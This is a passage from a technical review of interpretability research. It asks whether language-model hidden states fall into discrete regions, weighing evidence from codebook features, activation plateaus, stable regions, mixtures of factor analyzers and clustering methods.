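Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the worry that some features vary by degree. They suggest that a network could use different codes for different levels of a quantity, or activate several codes at once or at neighbouring tokens. This might keep the network's predictions accurate, but a concept such as sentiment would then no longer correspond to a single code.

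Other explanations are possible. Rare features, including dangerous ones, may have no code of their own, which would barely affect average accuracy. Limited capacity clearly caused some of the lost accuracy, since increasing the number of codes per head from eight to 64 recovered nearly half of it. Imperfect training may also have contributed, since raising the codes' learning rate tenfold in the 16-codebook feedforward version increased accuracy by four to five points.

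### Imposed and discovered discreteness

These experiments show that discrete codes are sufficient for much of the task, but not that an ordinary model is discrete, because training can reorganise a network to suit the bottleneck. Tamkin and colleagues say that they are interpreting a new network. The region and dictionary readings are claims about a model's hidden states before anyone rounds them.

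A fairer test of the original model is to freeze its weights and train only the codes. When Tamkin and colleagues did this with the Wikipedia model, accuracy was 31%, compared with 46% when they trained the whole network. For the 100-state machine, with codebooks only on the attention heads, 58% of transitions were legal, compared with 96%. They did not tune each version thoroughly, so better codes may exist. Still, most of the success of codebook features depended on changing the network.

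In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) also left the model's weights unchanged. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, replaces each word's hidden state at one layer with one of 400 codes, and trains a separate decoder to reconstruct the hidden states four layers later. The decoder also receives the states that the codes replaced, so a good reconstruction would not show that the codes contain everything important. They tested the method on BERT and RoBERTa, two older models fine-tuned for each task, and on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, which received only prompts. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, detect toxic comments, and sort news into four topics.

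To test whether the codes mattered, they found the word that contributed most to each prediction and looked up its code. They then subtracted the component along that code's direction from the vector for the whole text, and classified the result with a probe trained on unmodified vectors. For RoBERTa on film reviews, the probe's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. It fell only to 81.9% when they removed a random direction and to 62.0% when they removed another code's direction, so the effect was fairly specific to the chosen code.

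That result was extreme. On the same reviews, the drop was 13.3% for Llama and 30.0% for Qwen. On news, it was only 1.6% for Llama. Of the five methods compared, CLVQ-VAE produced the largest drop in five of the 12 combinations of model and task.

An accuracy of 5.9% on a two-way choice also means that the removal pushed the vectors across the probe's decision boundary without erasing the sentiment. If the sentiment had been erased, the probe would have been right about half the time, whereas reversing its actual answers would make it right 94% of the time. The test can't establish discreteness either. It treats each code as a direction, so it would give the same result whether the hidden states formed separate clumps or spread smoothly along that direction.

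Fourteen people took part in a test of whether humans could interpret the codes. They saw word clouds made from the words that shared a code with the most important word in a film review, and guessed without seeing the review whether the model had judged it positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for word clouds from a clustering method. The test covered only 19 sentences, but it suggests that the codes carry some information about the model's judgment. In RoBERTa, for example, the word "entertainment" received one code in a negative review and a different one in a positive review.

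The number of codes in use depended on the method's settings. Garg and colleagues measured it with perplexity, the number of equally common codes that would produce the same diversity. For RoBERTa on film reviews, perplexity rose from 30 to 185 as the codebook grew from 50 to 1,200 entries. Raising the weight of one training-loss term from 0 to 1 reduced perplexity from 213 to 24. If the hidden states contained a definite number of categories, one would expect the count to vary less.

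Even on a frozen model, a codebook can capture information from a space without clear boundaries. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) trained an eight-entry codebook on a frozen video model, V-JEPA 2. The frequencies of the codes differed significantly between types of action, but the codes carried at most 0.117 bits of information about the type, out of a maximum that Liu puts at 3 bits. Different actions largely shared the same codes, and Liu describes the differences as graded rather than categorical.

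### Codes in recent language models

Some language models now learn codes from the start of training. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that averages the hidden states of each group of four tokens and cuts the average into segments, each with a codebook of 64 entries. The model then predicts the next group's codes and uses them to help predict the tokens. With 12 segments, there are 64¹², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, possible combinations of codes. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows only about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token texts, so the codes need not reduce the number of distinctions.

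The Intern-NCP Team (2026), in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, scaled the method to a model with 8.9 billion parameters and 32 codebooks of 128 entries each. The model matched the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, the ordinary model it was based on, after 51.3% of the training tokens, though it has more parameters. In a shorter comparison, it came close to the loss of an ordinary model of equal size while using 85% of the computation.

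Neither model has to pass its information through discrete codes. Each predicts a weighted average of codes, which can vary smoothly, and adds it to unrounded token states. The training target is also the unrounded average. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a stricter design for reasoning steps. It converts rendered reasoning text into discrete codes and discards the continuous features after training, so the decoder that turns the steps back into text receives only the codes.

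The smaller models also suggest that the gains depend little on the exact codes. When Liu and colleagues removed both training terms for the codes from a 160-million-parameter model but kept its architecture, average accuracy on nine tasks fell only from 40.3% to 39.6%. With 8 entries in each codebook instead of 64, average accuracy was 40.0%.

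## Stable regions around hidden states

Researchers have used sensitivity tests to find out whether ordinary models, which have no codebook, form regions with borders on their own. They move hidden states in small steps and record how the output changes.

### Pieces on which a network is linear

Some borders follow directly from the way networks are built. A neuron in a feedforward block takes a weighted sum of its inputs. The simplest kind, a ReLU, passes the sum on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so it works as a switch. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, x and y, and two such neurons read it:

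output = 3 · max(0, x − 1) + 2 · max(0, y − 2)

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | 3x − 3 |
| off | on | 2y − 4 |
| on | on | 3x + 2y − 7 |

The lines x = 1 and y = 2 cut the plane into four pieces, and within each piece the output follows a single linear formula. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) calls these pieces polytopes, the general name for flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions, and labels each one with a code that lists which neurons are on. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing a code always form one convex polytope, and that a network of N neurons, each with k linear parts, has at most kᴺ such codes, so it divides its space into finitely many regions.

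There are far too many polytopes for each to be a concept. Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, has 24 layers with 4,864 switches each, which allows up to 2¹¹⁶⁷³⁶ codes, a number with more than 35,000 digits. Many codes can never occur (three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, although three switches allow eight codes), but the number of polytopes still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the number of polytopes for an idealised transformer. Most current language models also use smooth switches, so their polytopes have blurred edges.

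Polytopes are also too small. Neighbouring polytopes usually differ by a single switch, and the output does not jump at the border between them. In the example above, moving x from 0.99 to 1.01 turns on the first neuron but changes the output by only 0.03.

Black and colleagues therefore suggested that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes in which the network transforms inputs similarly. When they clustered the codes from GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, one cluster in an early layer contained both "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different words for the patients in medical trials. In an image classifier, they found more polytope borders per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small, but it grew in layers closer to the output and did not appear in an untrained network.

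They also expected that when they lengthened or shortened a hidden state, the predicted class would change where borders were dense, but many changes occurred far from the origin, where borders were sparse. They also found directions whose meaning stayed largely the same across polytopes. These results left them unsure whether the polytope view was worth its extra complexity.

### Plateaus in GPT-2

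Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, searched for larger stable regions by measuring the output itself. They had theoretical reason to expect such regions, because superposition causes interference, and if a network kept computing with it, the errors would grow from layer to layer. Toy models suggest that a network needs some form of error correction to prevent this.

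A threshold can filter out interference between features. Suppose a neuron takes a reading r of one feature and outputs max(0, r − 0.3). A feature that is present gives a reading of 1 and an output of 0.7, while interference of 0.1 gives an output of zero. If the hidden state moves a distance of 1 in a random direction, and the change spreads evenly over 100 features at right angles to one another, each reading changes by 0.1 and features that were off stay below the threshold. A push of the same length along one feature changes its reading by 1, which is enough to cross the threshold. The theory therefore predicts that small changes to a hidden state have little effect, and that a push towards a feature takes effect at a shorter distance than a random one.

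To test the first prediction, Heimersheim and Mendel gave GPT-2 Small texts of ten tokens and rotated the last token's hidden state after the first layer, keeping its length fixed. They measured the effect on the output with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees for hidden states from real text, but it rose immediately for random vectors with the same mean and covariance (the pattern of variation across dimensions). They call the flat stretch an activation plateau.

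The second prediction also seemed to hold at first, since a push towards another real hidden state had more effect than a push towards an artificial one. But in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), Daniel Lee showed that the comparison was flawed because both kinds of push had involved subtracting the original hidden state, which by itself tends to change the output more. Heimersheim then added to the original report that this might explain much of the difference.

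### From one prompt to another

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) followed straight lines between pairs of real hidden states to see what lies beyond the plateau around each one. One pair comes from the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The model's top prediction for the next word is "quiet" after the first prompt and "a" after the second.

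Let A and B be the hidden states at the last token of each prompt, after the first layer. Janiak and colleagues ran the model on the first prompt but replaced A with A + α(B − A), a point some fraction α of the way to B. They used 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each they recorded F, the residual stream at the last token after the final layer, and computed its distance from the unmodified result:

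d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Dividing by d(1) puts all pairs on a common scale. If the output moved away at a constant rate, the curve of d(α)/d(1) against α would be a straight line with a slope of 1. If the whole change happened within a tenth of the path, the slope there would be about 10.

For "very" and "in", the curve from Qwen2-0.5B started flat, rose steeply and then flattened again. Two other pairs of dissimilar prompts gave the same shape. A flat curve doesn't quite prove that the output stayed the same, because F could move while staying equally far from where it started. But the difference between the scores of the two top predictions followed a similar curve, so the model also shifted abruptly from one prediction to the other.

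Janiak and colleagues then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books to test OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. The median curve was steeper in larger models. Curves for models with random weights were almost straight. They steepened during training, though the steepening levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model.

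They also drew maps of flat slices through the space, each passing through three real hidden states. They coloured every point by how closely its output matched the output for each of the three. For OLMo-7B, the map was a smooth blend of colours before training. During training, it turned into solid patches with increasingly sharp borders, and in some slices a patch appeared to split in two.

These patches are much larger than polytopes. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of switches had different settings at the start and end of a path, while the output typically crossed only one border. The path must cross even more polytope borders than this count shows, because the count leaves out the other layers and any switch that flipped and flipped back.

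### What the regions might be

Janiak and colleagues also tested pairs of prompts with similar meanings, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust". These pairs gave nearly straight curves, which they took as a sign that both hidden states were in the same region. This is weak evidence, because dividing by d(1) hides how large the change in output was, and the models with random weights, which have no stable regions, also gave nearly straight curves.

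The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models predict more precisely even for very similar prompts. If so, a region that holds both "mist" and "dust" in a small model may split into two in a larger one.

The regions may also have more to do with tokens than with concepts. Among the random pairs in Qwen2-0.5B, those with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, while those with a slope above 10 ended in different tokens. One low-slope pair consisted of a passage about a tune and another about selling furniture, both ending in "the". This is expected because after a single layer, a hidden state still consists largely of its token's embedding. Interpolating after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, where context has had more influence, gave a smoother curve that still had a clear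 jump.

Nobody counted the regions, and their number is hard to estimate from random pairs of hidden states. Two random hidden states would fall in different regions 90% of the time if there were ten equally common regions, and 99.99% of the time if there were ten thousand. Either number could produce a steep median curve.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, Google's family of open models. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) later reported plateaus in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. That experiment rotated hidden states instead of moving between pairs of them, so the earlier Gemma result may have depended on the method or on the version of Gemma.

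### Which parts of the model produce plateaus

In 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the plateaus through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large and found that no single layer creates them. The plateaus were flatter and the jump steeper when more layers lay between the point where they changed the hidden state and the point where they measured the effect.

To find which parts of the model cause the plateaus, they froze either the attention blocks or the feedforward blocks by replacing each block's output with its average over the whole path, so that the output no longer changed with the hidden state. Freezing attention made little difference, but freezing the feedforward blocks removed the plateaus completely. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also attribute the effect mainly to feedforward layers, based on experiments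 with newer models.

Shinkle and Heimersheim then tested whether plateaus require layer normalisation, which rescales a hidden state before each block reads it. A version of GPT-2 Large retrained without this step gave almost identical curves, so plateaus can arise without it, though it may still contribute to them in models that have it. They also counted how many feedforward switches flipped per unit of distance and found a moderate increase where the output jumped. The border of a stable region therefore seems to be where many polytope borders lie close together.

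### Error correction and its rivals

The evidence suggests that plateaus are not just an effect of the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The softmax could produce plateaus because it flattens out when one token's score is far ahead. With two candidates, a lead of 10 gives the leading token a probability of 99.995%, and cutting the lead to 8 only lowers it to 99.97%. But Janiak and colleagues measured before the softmax and still saw plateaus. When Heimersheim and Mendel changed hidden states at the twelfth layer instead of the second, the contrast between real and random vectors disappeared. It should have remained if the conversion to probabilities had caused it. Attention also uses a softmax, but freezing attention left the plateaus in place.

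The vocabulary is another candidate. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the tokens divide the final layer's hidden states into cells, one for each token that can have the highest score. OLMo has at most 50,304 cells, the size of its vocabulary, whatever concepts it represents. These cells cannot explain the plateaus directly, because the scores at the final layer change steadily both within a cell and across its border, where only the highest-scoring token switches.

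Hidden states may also lie near the borders of these cells. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) measures how close a hidden state is to a border by its margin, the difference between its two highest scores. By a theorem the paper takes from the earlier work, the share of hidden states with a margin below ε is roughly proportional to ε when ε is small, provided that the hidden states form a smooth surface and meet some further conditions. If no hidden states lay near the borders, this share would be zero for small enough ε.

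Discrete tokens could still cause plateaus indirectly, through training. The model learns from texts that end in words such as "very" or "in", but never from a text that ends halfway between two words. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledged that their plateau result might mainly show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on inputs unlike its training data.

In a comment on their report, the researcher Lawrence Chan argued that plateaus should appear in any model that works well. He reasoned that many slightly different texts should lead to the same prediction, so a good model must give similar outputs for similar hidden states, with or without superposition. Heimersheim replied that this explains why a model should be insensitive to small changes but not the mechanism that makes it insensitive, and that some form of error correction still seems necessary.

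Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a sharper test. If a network has thresholds for individual features, a push divided between two features should need to be larger to have an effect than a push along one. They built candidate features by averaging the differences between hidden states for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated hidden states towards mixtures of two such directions until the output changed by a set amount. Suppose this takes a distance of s₀ along the first direction alone and t₀ along the second alone. They fitted the mixtures, with distances s and t along the two directions, to the formula

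(s/s₀)ᵖ + (t/t₀)ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, mixing directions makes no difference once we adjust for each direction's sensitivity. If p is very large, each direction has its own independent threshold, so an even mixture of two directions must be about 41% longer than a push along one direction to cross a threshold.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for 318 pairs of candidate features and between 1.97 and 2.02 for several kinds of control direction. The candidate features also had values above 2 in five other models. The effect is consistent but small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture has to be only about 5% longer than at p = 2. It may be small partly because the candidate directions are imperfect. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that a high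 p does not prove that a direction is a feature, because preliminary searches for directions with a high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

If error correction causes the plateaus, they support the dictionary reading at least as much as the region reading. A region would then be a set of hidden states with the same features above their thresholds. There could be as many regions as combinations of features, far too many to inspect. A threshold like the one in the example suppresses only absent features. Once a feature is active, its strength can still vary and affect later layers, so plateaus of this kind do not show that concepts have discrete values.

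Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention another possibility, that hidden states lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Almost every random push would then move the hidden state off the surface. If later layers brought it back, the output would show a plateau, even if moving along the surface changed the output smoothly. Later layers do undo some changes. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the effect of a vector added to the residual stream shrank over the following layers, and *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes a similar, attractor-like recovery that was strongest after changes in the middle layers. This kind of recovery is compatible with both separate regions and a continuous surface.

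### Borders in newer models

Paths between real hidden states are therefore more informative than random pushes. Finlayson and colleagues tested such paths in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They drew a circle through two hidden states, passed its points through a few middle layers, and measured how fast the output changed along the circle. Paths between hidden states from real text had a stretch where the output changed much faster, which they call a barrier. Paths between artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance usually had no barrier. In each model, a randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair at least 94% of the time.

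Finlayson and colleagues used the same method to find regions for whole languages. They took hidden states from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles and mapped the space along the directions from English to the other two. Each language had its own region, and the English one was the largest. When they moved a hidden state from the English region into the Chinese one, the model's top prediction switched from English to Chinese text.

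They then used these regions to steer the model. Adding a fixed vector to hidden states from English text made Llama choose a Chinese token 59% of the time, or 68% with the best fixed strength. Choosing the strength separately for each hidden state, so that the state landed at the most stable point of the neighbouring region, raised this to 69%. On web text from outside Wikipedia, this method reached 78%, compared with 75% for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but it shows that the regions' borders help predict what an intervention will do.

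The number of regions depends on the choice of slice. In slices through three random hidden states, each state had its own region, but in slices along the language directions, different hidden states from English text shared one region. Counting English as one region would therefore give a very different total from counting two hidden states as separate regions whenever a barrier lies between them.

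Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, argue against treating language models as discrete at all. They modified the attention calculation so that a token could count for less than one token, without changing the models' weights. They gave Llama 3 8B a sentence containing the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they reduced how much the four "apple" tokens counted, the most likely answer went from 4 to 3 to 2 to 1. Across 200 such tasks, the models gave on average 190% more distinct answers than they would have by simply counting tokens.

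The probabilities of the answers changed smoothly, but each number was still the most probable answer over a range of weights. The experiment shows that the models can handle in-between inputs, but it does not rule out regions where the output is fairly stable. Marro and colleagues also report that embeddings halfway between two tokens can have a meaning distinct from both. A path between two hidden states may therefore pass through a third region instead of crossing a single border.

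The points on the paths were artificial, so none of these experiments tested whether ordinary text produces hidden states at the borders. Finlayson and colleagues also leave open what happens among very similar hidden states, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts. They expect a more complicated picture there and suggest that these states may lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

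## Clusters of hidden states and the variation inside them

Clustering methods sort hidden states from ordinary text into groups whose members lie close together. If the region reading is right, these groups should match categories, and few hidden states should fall between them.

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered BERT's hidden states for about 210,000 words from news articles. They started with each hidden state in its own group and kept merging the most similar groups until 1,000 were left. Annotators looked at 279 groups from the last layer and found 243 of them meaningful. One group contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and the group most similar to it contained decimal numbers used for sums of money.

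The researchers chose 1,000 groups because they wanted few very large groups and few tiny ones. Two standard methods for choosing the number had given unreliable results. A smaller number would often have worked too, since 142 of 187 groups were still meaningful when merged with their most closely related group. The groups had irregular shapes, so assigning new words to the group with the nearest centre was inaccurate.

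### A centre and an offset

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) gives each region a shape as well as a centre. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied this statistical model from the 1990s to language models. It describes a hidden state x in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the centre of the region. The columns of the matrix Wₖ are the few directions in which the region's hidden states mainly vary, and z lists the position along each of them. ε is noise that affects each number in the hidden state independently. In this model, z and ε follow bell curves, so each region is a cloud that is densest at its centre and stretched along its own directions. The cloud's covariance is Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ contains the noise variances.

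Since the clouds overlap, the model assigns hidden states to regions by probability:

Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) ÷ [π₁ N(x | μ₁, C₁) + π₂ N(x | μ₂, C₂) + …]

The weight πₖ is the share of all hidden states that come from region k, and N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) is the density of that region's cloud at x.

Suppose there are two equally common regions in a plane, each with one direction and a noise variance of 1. Region A has its centre at (2, 1) and the direction (3, 0), so its variance is 3² + 1 = 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. Region B has its centre at (9, 1) and the direction (0, 3), so its variances are the other way round. The hidden state (6, 1) is closer to the centre of B, but it almost certainly belongs to A:

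| Region | Distance d from centre | Horizontal variance v | exp(−d² ÷ 2v) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 0.449 | 97.6% |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.011 | 2.4% |

The best estimate of z in region A is (3 × 4) ÷ (1 + 3²) = 1.2. The model therefore reconstructs the hidden state as (2, 1) + 1.2 × (3, 0) = (5.6, 1) and treats the remaining 0.4 as noise.

An MFA combines elements of the region and dictionary readings. The choice of region is discrete, while the offset inside it is a sum of directions with continuous strengths. These directions apply only inside their own region, unlike the entries in an SAE's dictionary. Rotating them within the region's subspace also leaves the cloud unchanged, so a single direction has no fixed meaning.

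### Narrow and broad regions

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on hidden states from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million hidden states per MFA. Each MFA had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region. For Llama, an MFA reduces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers to a region and ten coordinates.

Some regions were narrow and contained a single word or pattern. One in Llama formed around the word "National". Moving a hidden state towards its centre made words such as "Institute", "Museum" and "Championship" more likely. One of its local directions made "League", "Football" and "Hockey" more likely, and another did the same for "Commission", "Committee" and "Congress". Other regions were broad and covered a theme, such as film genres, with local directions for fantasy, television and detective stories.

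As the number of regions increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's were still broad at 32,000. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture may partly explain this. An automated judge classified the regions, and its labels matched those of three people on all 29 regions in a sample.

A region is often only part of a concept. For example, happiness, surprise and other feelings had separate regions that lay near one another and together covered emotions. Of 670 regions from the MFAs with 8,000 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared it with all three.

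A hidden state's position inside a region contains a good deal of information. K-means, a simpler method that keeps only the centres, had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared reconstruction error of an MFA with the same number of regions. At all four layers, an MFA with 1,000 regions did about as well as or better than K-means with 32,000. This is a problem for the region reading, which implies that the exact position inside a region should not matter.

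Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs, the main alternative method, had lower reconstruction error in every setting, but in their results the largest MFA had lower error at two of the four layers. They also judged how much of each decomposition made sense in context, and found that 96% did for the MFAs and 29% for the SAEs. The standards differed, though, because people compared the MFA offsets with neighbouring examples, while an automated judge compared SAE latents with existing descriptions.

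### Interventions on regions

Shafran and colleagues ran a localization benchmark to find out whether the model uses these parts. A method has to find the part of a hidden state that holds a certain piece of information, so that changing this part changes the model's answer as expected. Three tasks concern facts about an entity, such as the continent of a city, and the fourth concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is for DAS, which uses labelled examples to search for the best subspace.

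| Model and task | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE on all eight, but it is less clear that the regions were the reason. These MFAs were much smaller than the others, with 25 to 250 regions, and learned from the benchmark's own prompts. On the tasks about entities, a single factor analyzer, which has one centre and no division into regions, did just as well. Multiple choice provides better evidence that the regions helped, because a single factor analyzer reached only 35% there in either model. Using the centres of Gemma's MFA without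 the local directions reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%, so the position inside a region mattered as well.

For steering, they moved hidden states part of the way towards a region's centre:

new hidden state = (1 − α) × old hidden state + α × μₖ

An automated judge rated the resulting text for fluency and how well it matched the region's description. The median score in Gemma was about twice that of SAE latents. In Llama it was about a third higher on average, with a weaker result at the earlier layer. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method. In a separate test on Gemma, moving the hidden state towards the centre scored 0.24 on average and adding the centre to it scored 0.12, so centres seem to work better as locations than as directions.

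*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested MFAs on six concepts with many instances, such as animals and countries. It sampled points from the part of the space that a method assigned to a concept, moved hidden states towards these points, and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2. A high score required fluent, relevant text that mentioned many different instances. In Gemma-3-1B, MFAs scored 1.40 and SAEs scored 0.99, but methods that fitted one flat subspace around the average of the concept's hidden states scored between 1.54 and 1.59.

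Much of this success came from where the points were centered. Random points around the same average, with no preferred directions, scored 1.39 in Gemma-3-1B, though they did much worse in the other three models. On days of the week, the MFA beat SAEs in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 0.32 and SAEs scored 1.40. The benchmark uses only one MFA region per concept, which puts the MFA at a disadvantage if a concept extends over several regions.

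### Choosing the number of regions

Shafran and colleagues chose the number of regions before training, just as one chooses the size of an SAE's dictionary. Adding regions reduced the reconstruction error, but with diminishing returns. For the earlier layer of Gemma, the error fell from 1.10 with 1,000 regions to 0.90 with 8,000 and 0.80 with 32,000. Steering did not consistently improve with more regions. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a larger MFA may mostly split broad concepts into narrower ones that still make sense. Their results therefore don't suggest that the hidden states divide into any particular number of regions.

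More data would not necessarily reveal such a number. Statisticians can estimate the number of clouds in a mixture by computing how probable each number is given the data. This works if the real clouds have the shape the model assumes. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if they don't, the probability of any particular number goes to zero as the data grow. According to *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015), the estimated number can likewise be expected to grow without limit when the data are not really a mixture of bell-curve clouds.

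Suppose, for example, that hidden states lie evenly around a ring. A few elongated clouds may describe a thousand of them well enough. With a million, the mismatch between the straight clouds and the curved ring becomes clear, and using more, shorter clouds gives a better fit. The best-fitting number of clouds keeps rising as the sample grows, even though the ring has no separate parts.

Groups can also be meaningful without gaps between them. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) sorted words and contexts by whether their positions along several continuous directions were positive or negative. In a small example, one direction picked out animals, a second narrowed these to mammals, and a third to felines. On simplified text from children's stories and Wikipedia, five to seven directions gave groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names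 and months. But each added direction doubles the number of possible groups.

K-means and MFAs assign every hidden state to some region, even one that lies halfway between two centres. HDBSCAN, another clustering method, looks for dense areas and labels everything else as noise. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applied it to the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. HDBSCAN classified 77.1% of the points as noise, so the paper used K-means with 12 clusters instead. This result gives no sign that most hidden states fall into well-separated clumps, but it is only a rough test, because each point was the average of the hidden states in a whole sentence, and averaging may blur groups that exist among single tokens.

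### Concept attractors

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, proposed a mechanism that would produce clusters. Their main example uses seven prompts on each of *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia, *Star Wars* and Harry Potter. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share few words, but their hidden states at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B lie close together. They suggest that the layers up to that point act together as a contraction, pulling the hidden states of all prompts on one subject towards the same small area, which they call an attractor.

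A contraction is a function that reduces the distance between any two points by at least some fixed factor. An example is the function that halves a number and adds 3. Applying it repeatedly gives 3, 4.5 and 5.25 when starting from 0, and 8, 7 and 6.5 when starting from 10. The distance between the two sequences halves at each step, and both approach 6.

The layer with the clearest groups depended on the type of subject. In Llama, it was layer 18 for literature, 19 for programming languages, 24 for fictional worlds and 27 for natural languages. Qwen2.5-7B showed similar groups at other layers.

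Chytas and Singh also found clusters inside clusters. At layer 16, arithmetic prompts separated first by the number of digits, then by whether they used addition or subtraction, and then by the number added or subtracted. Python programs split into object-oriented and procedural ones. English sentences from two datasets with different styles formed two clusters, which suggests that the clusters reflect style as well as language.

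They compare this nesting to a fractal and link it to the fractal that Shai and colleagues found in networks trained on Mess3. But Shai and colleagues could calculate their fractal in advance from the machine that produced the text. The clusters here have only a few levels of subdivision, as any sensible classification would. Still, the nesting makes the clusters harder to count, since English could be one cluster or two depending on the level.

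### Testing the contraction hypothesis

To support their hypothesis, Chytas and Singh fitted a contraction of the form φ(v) = Mv + t, where M is a matrix and t a vector. For each subject, they looked for the M, t and number of repetitions that best turned the prompts' vectors at layer 0 into their hidden states at layer 24. The fitted points were close to the actual hidden states.

The close fit is weak evidence of a contraction, because the procedure allows only contractions and would return one even if the model did something else. The procedure can also adjust far more numbers than it has to match. For Llama, M has almost 17 million entries, while seven prompts supply only about 29,000 numbers to match. A stronger test would fit the map on some prompts, predict where other prompts on the same subject end up, and check whether a map that isn't restricted to contractions predicts them better.

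Using a separate map for each subject also assumes part of what the hypothesis should explain, because choosing the map requires recognising the subject. A single contraction for all prompts would avoid this problem, but it would bring Narnia and *Star Wars* to the same place, because a contraction leaves only one point in place and repeating it brings every starting point there. A single function can have several attractors only if it moves some points further apart, as the model seems to do at the borders of stable regions.

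Chytas and Singh choose the layer by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of vectors, but contraction is about distance. Hidden states can become more similar in direction while moving farther apart. For example, if two vectors move from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (10, 5) and (5, 10), their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.8, but the distance between them grows from 1.4 to 7.1.

In their experiments, an attractor is the centroid of a concept's hidden states at the layer where the centroids are far apart relative to the spread around them. Even a random set of prompts has a centroid, so the existence of one doesn't show that anything pulls hidden states towards it. To show that, one would have to push hidden states away from the centroid and see whether later layers bring them back.

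### What a t-SNE plot can show

Much of the visual evidence for attractors comes from t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and keeps neighbours together where possible. In the plots by Chytas and Singh, each fictional world forms its own clump. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that data with almost no separation can produce the same plot as data with strong clusters.

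The reason is that adding a constant to all the squared distances between points doesn't change the result of t-SNE. Suppose two points on the same subject are 1 apart and two points on different subjects are 3 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 makes them 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. Points on different subjects are now only 4% further apart than points on the same subject, but the plot still shows two clear clumps.

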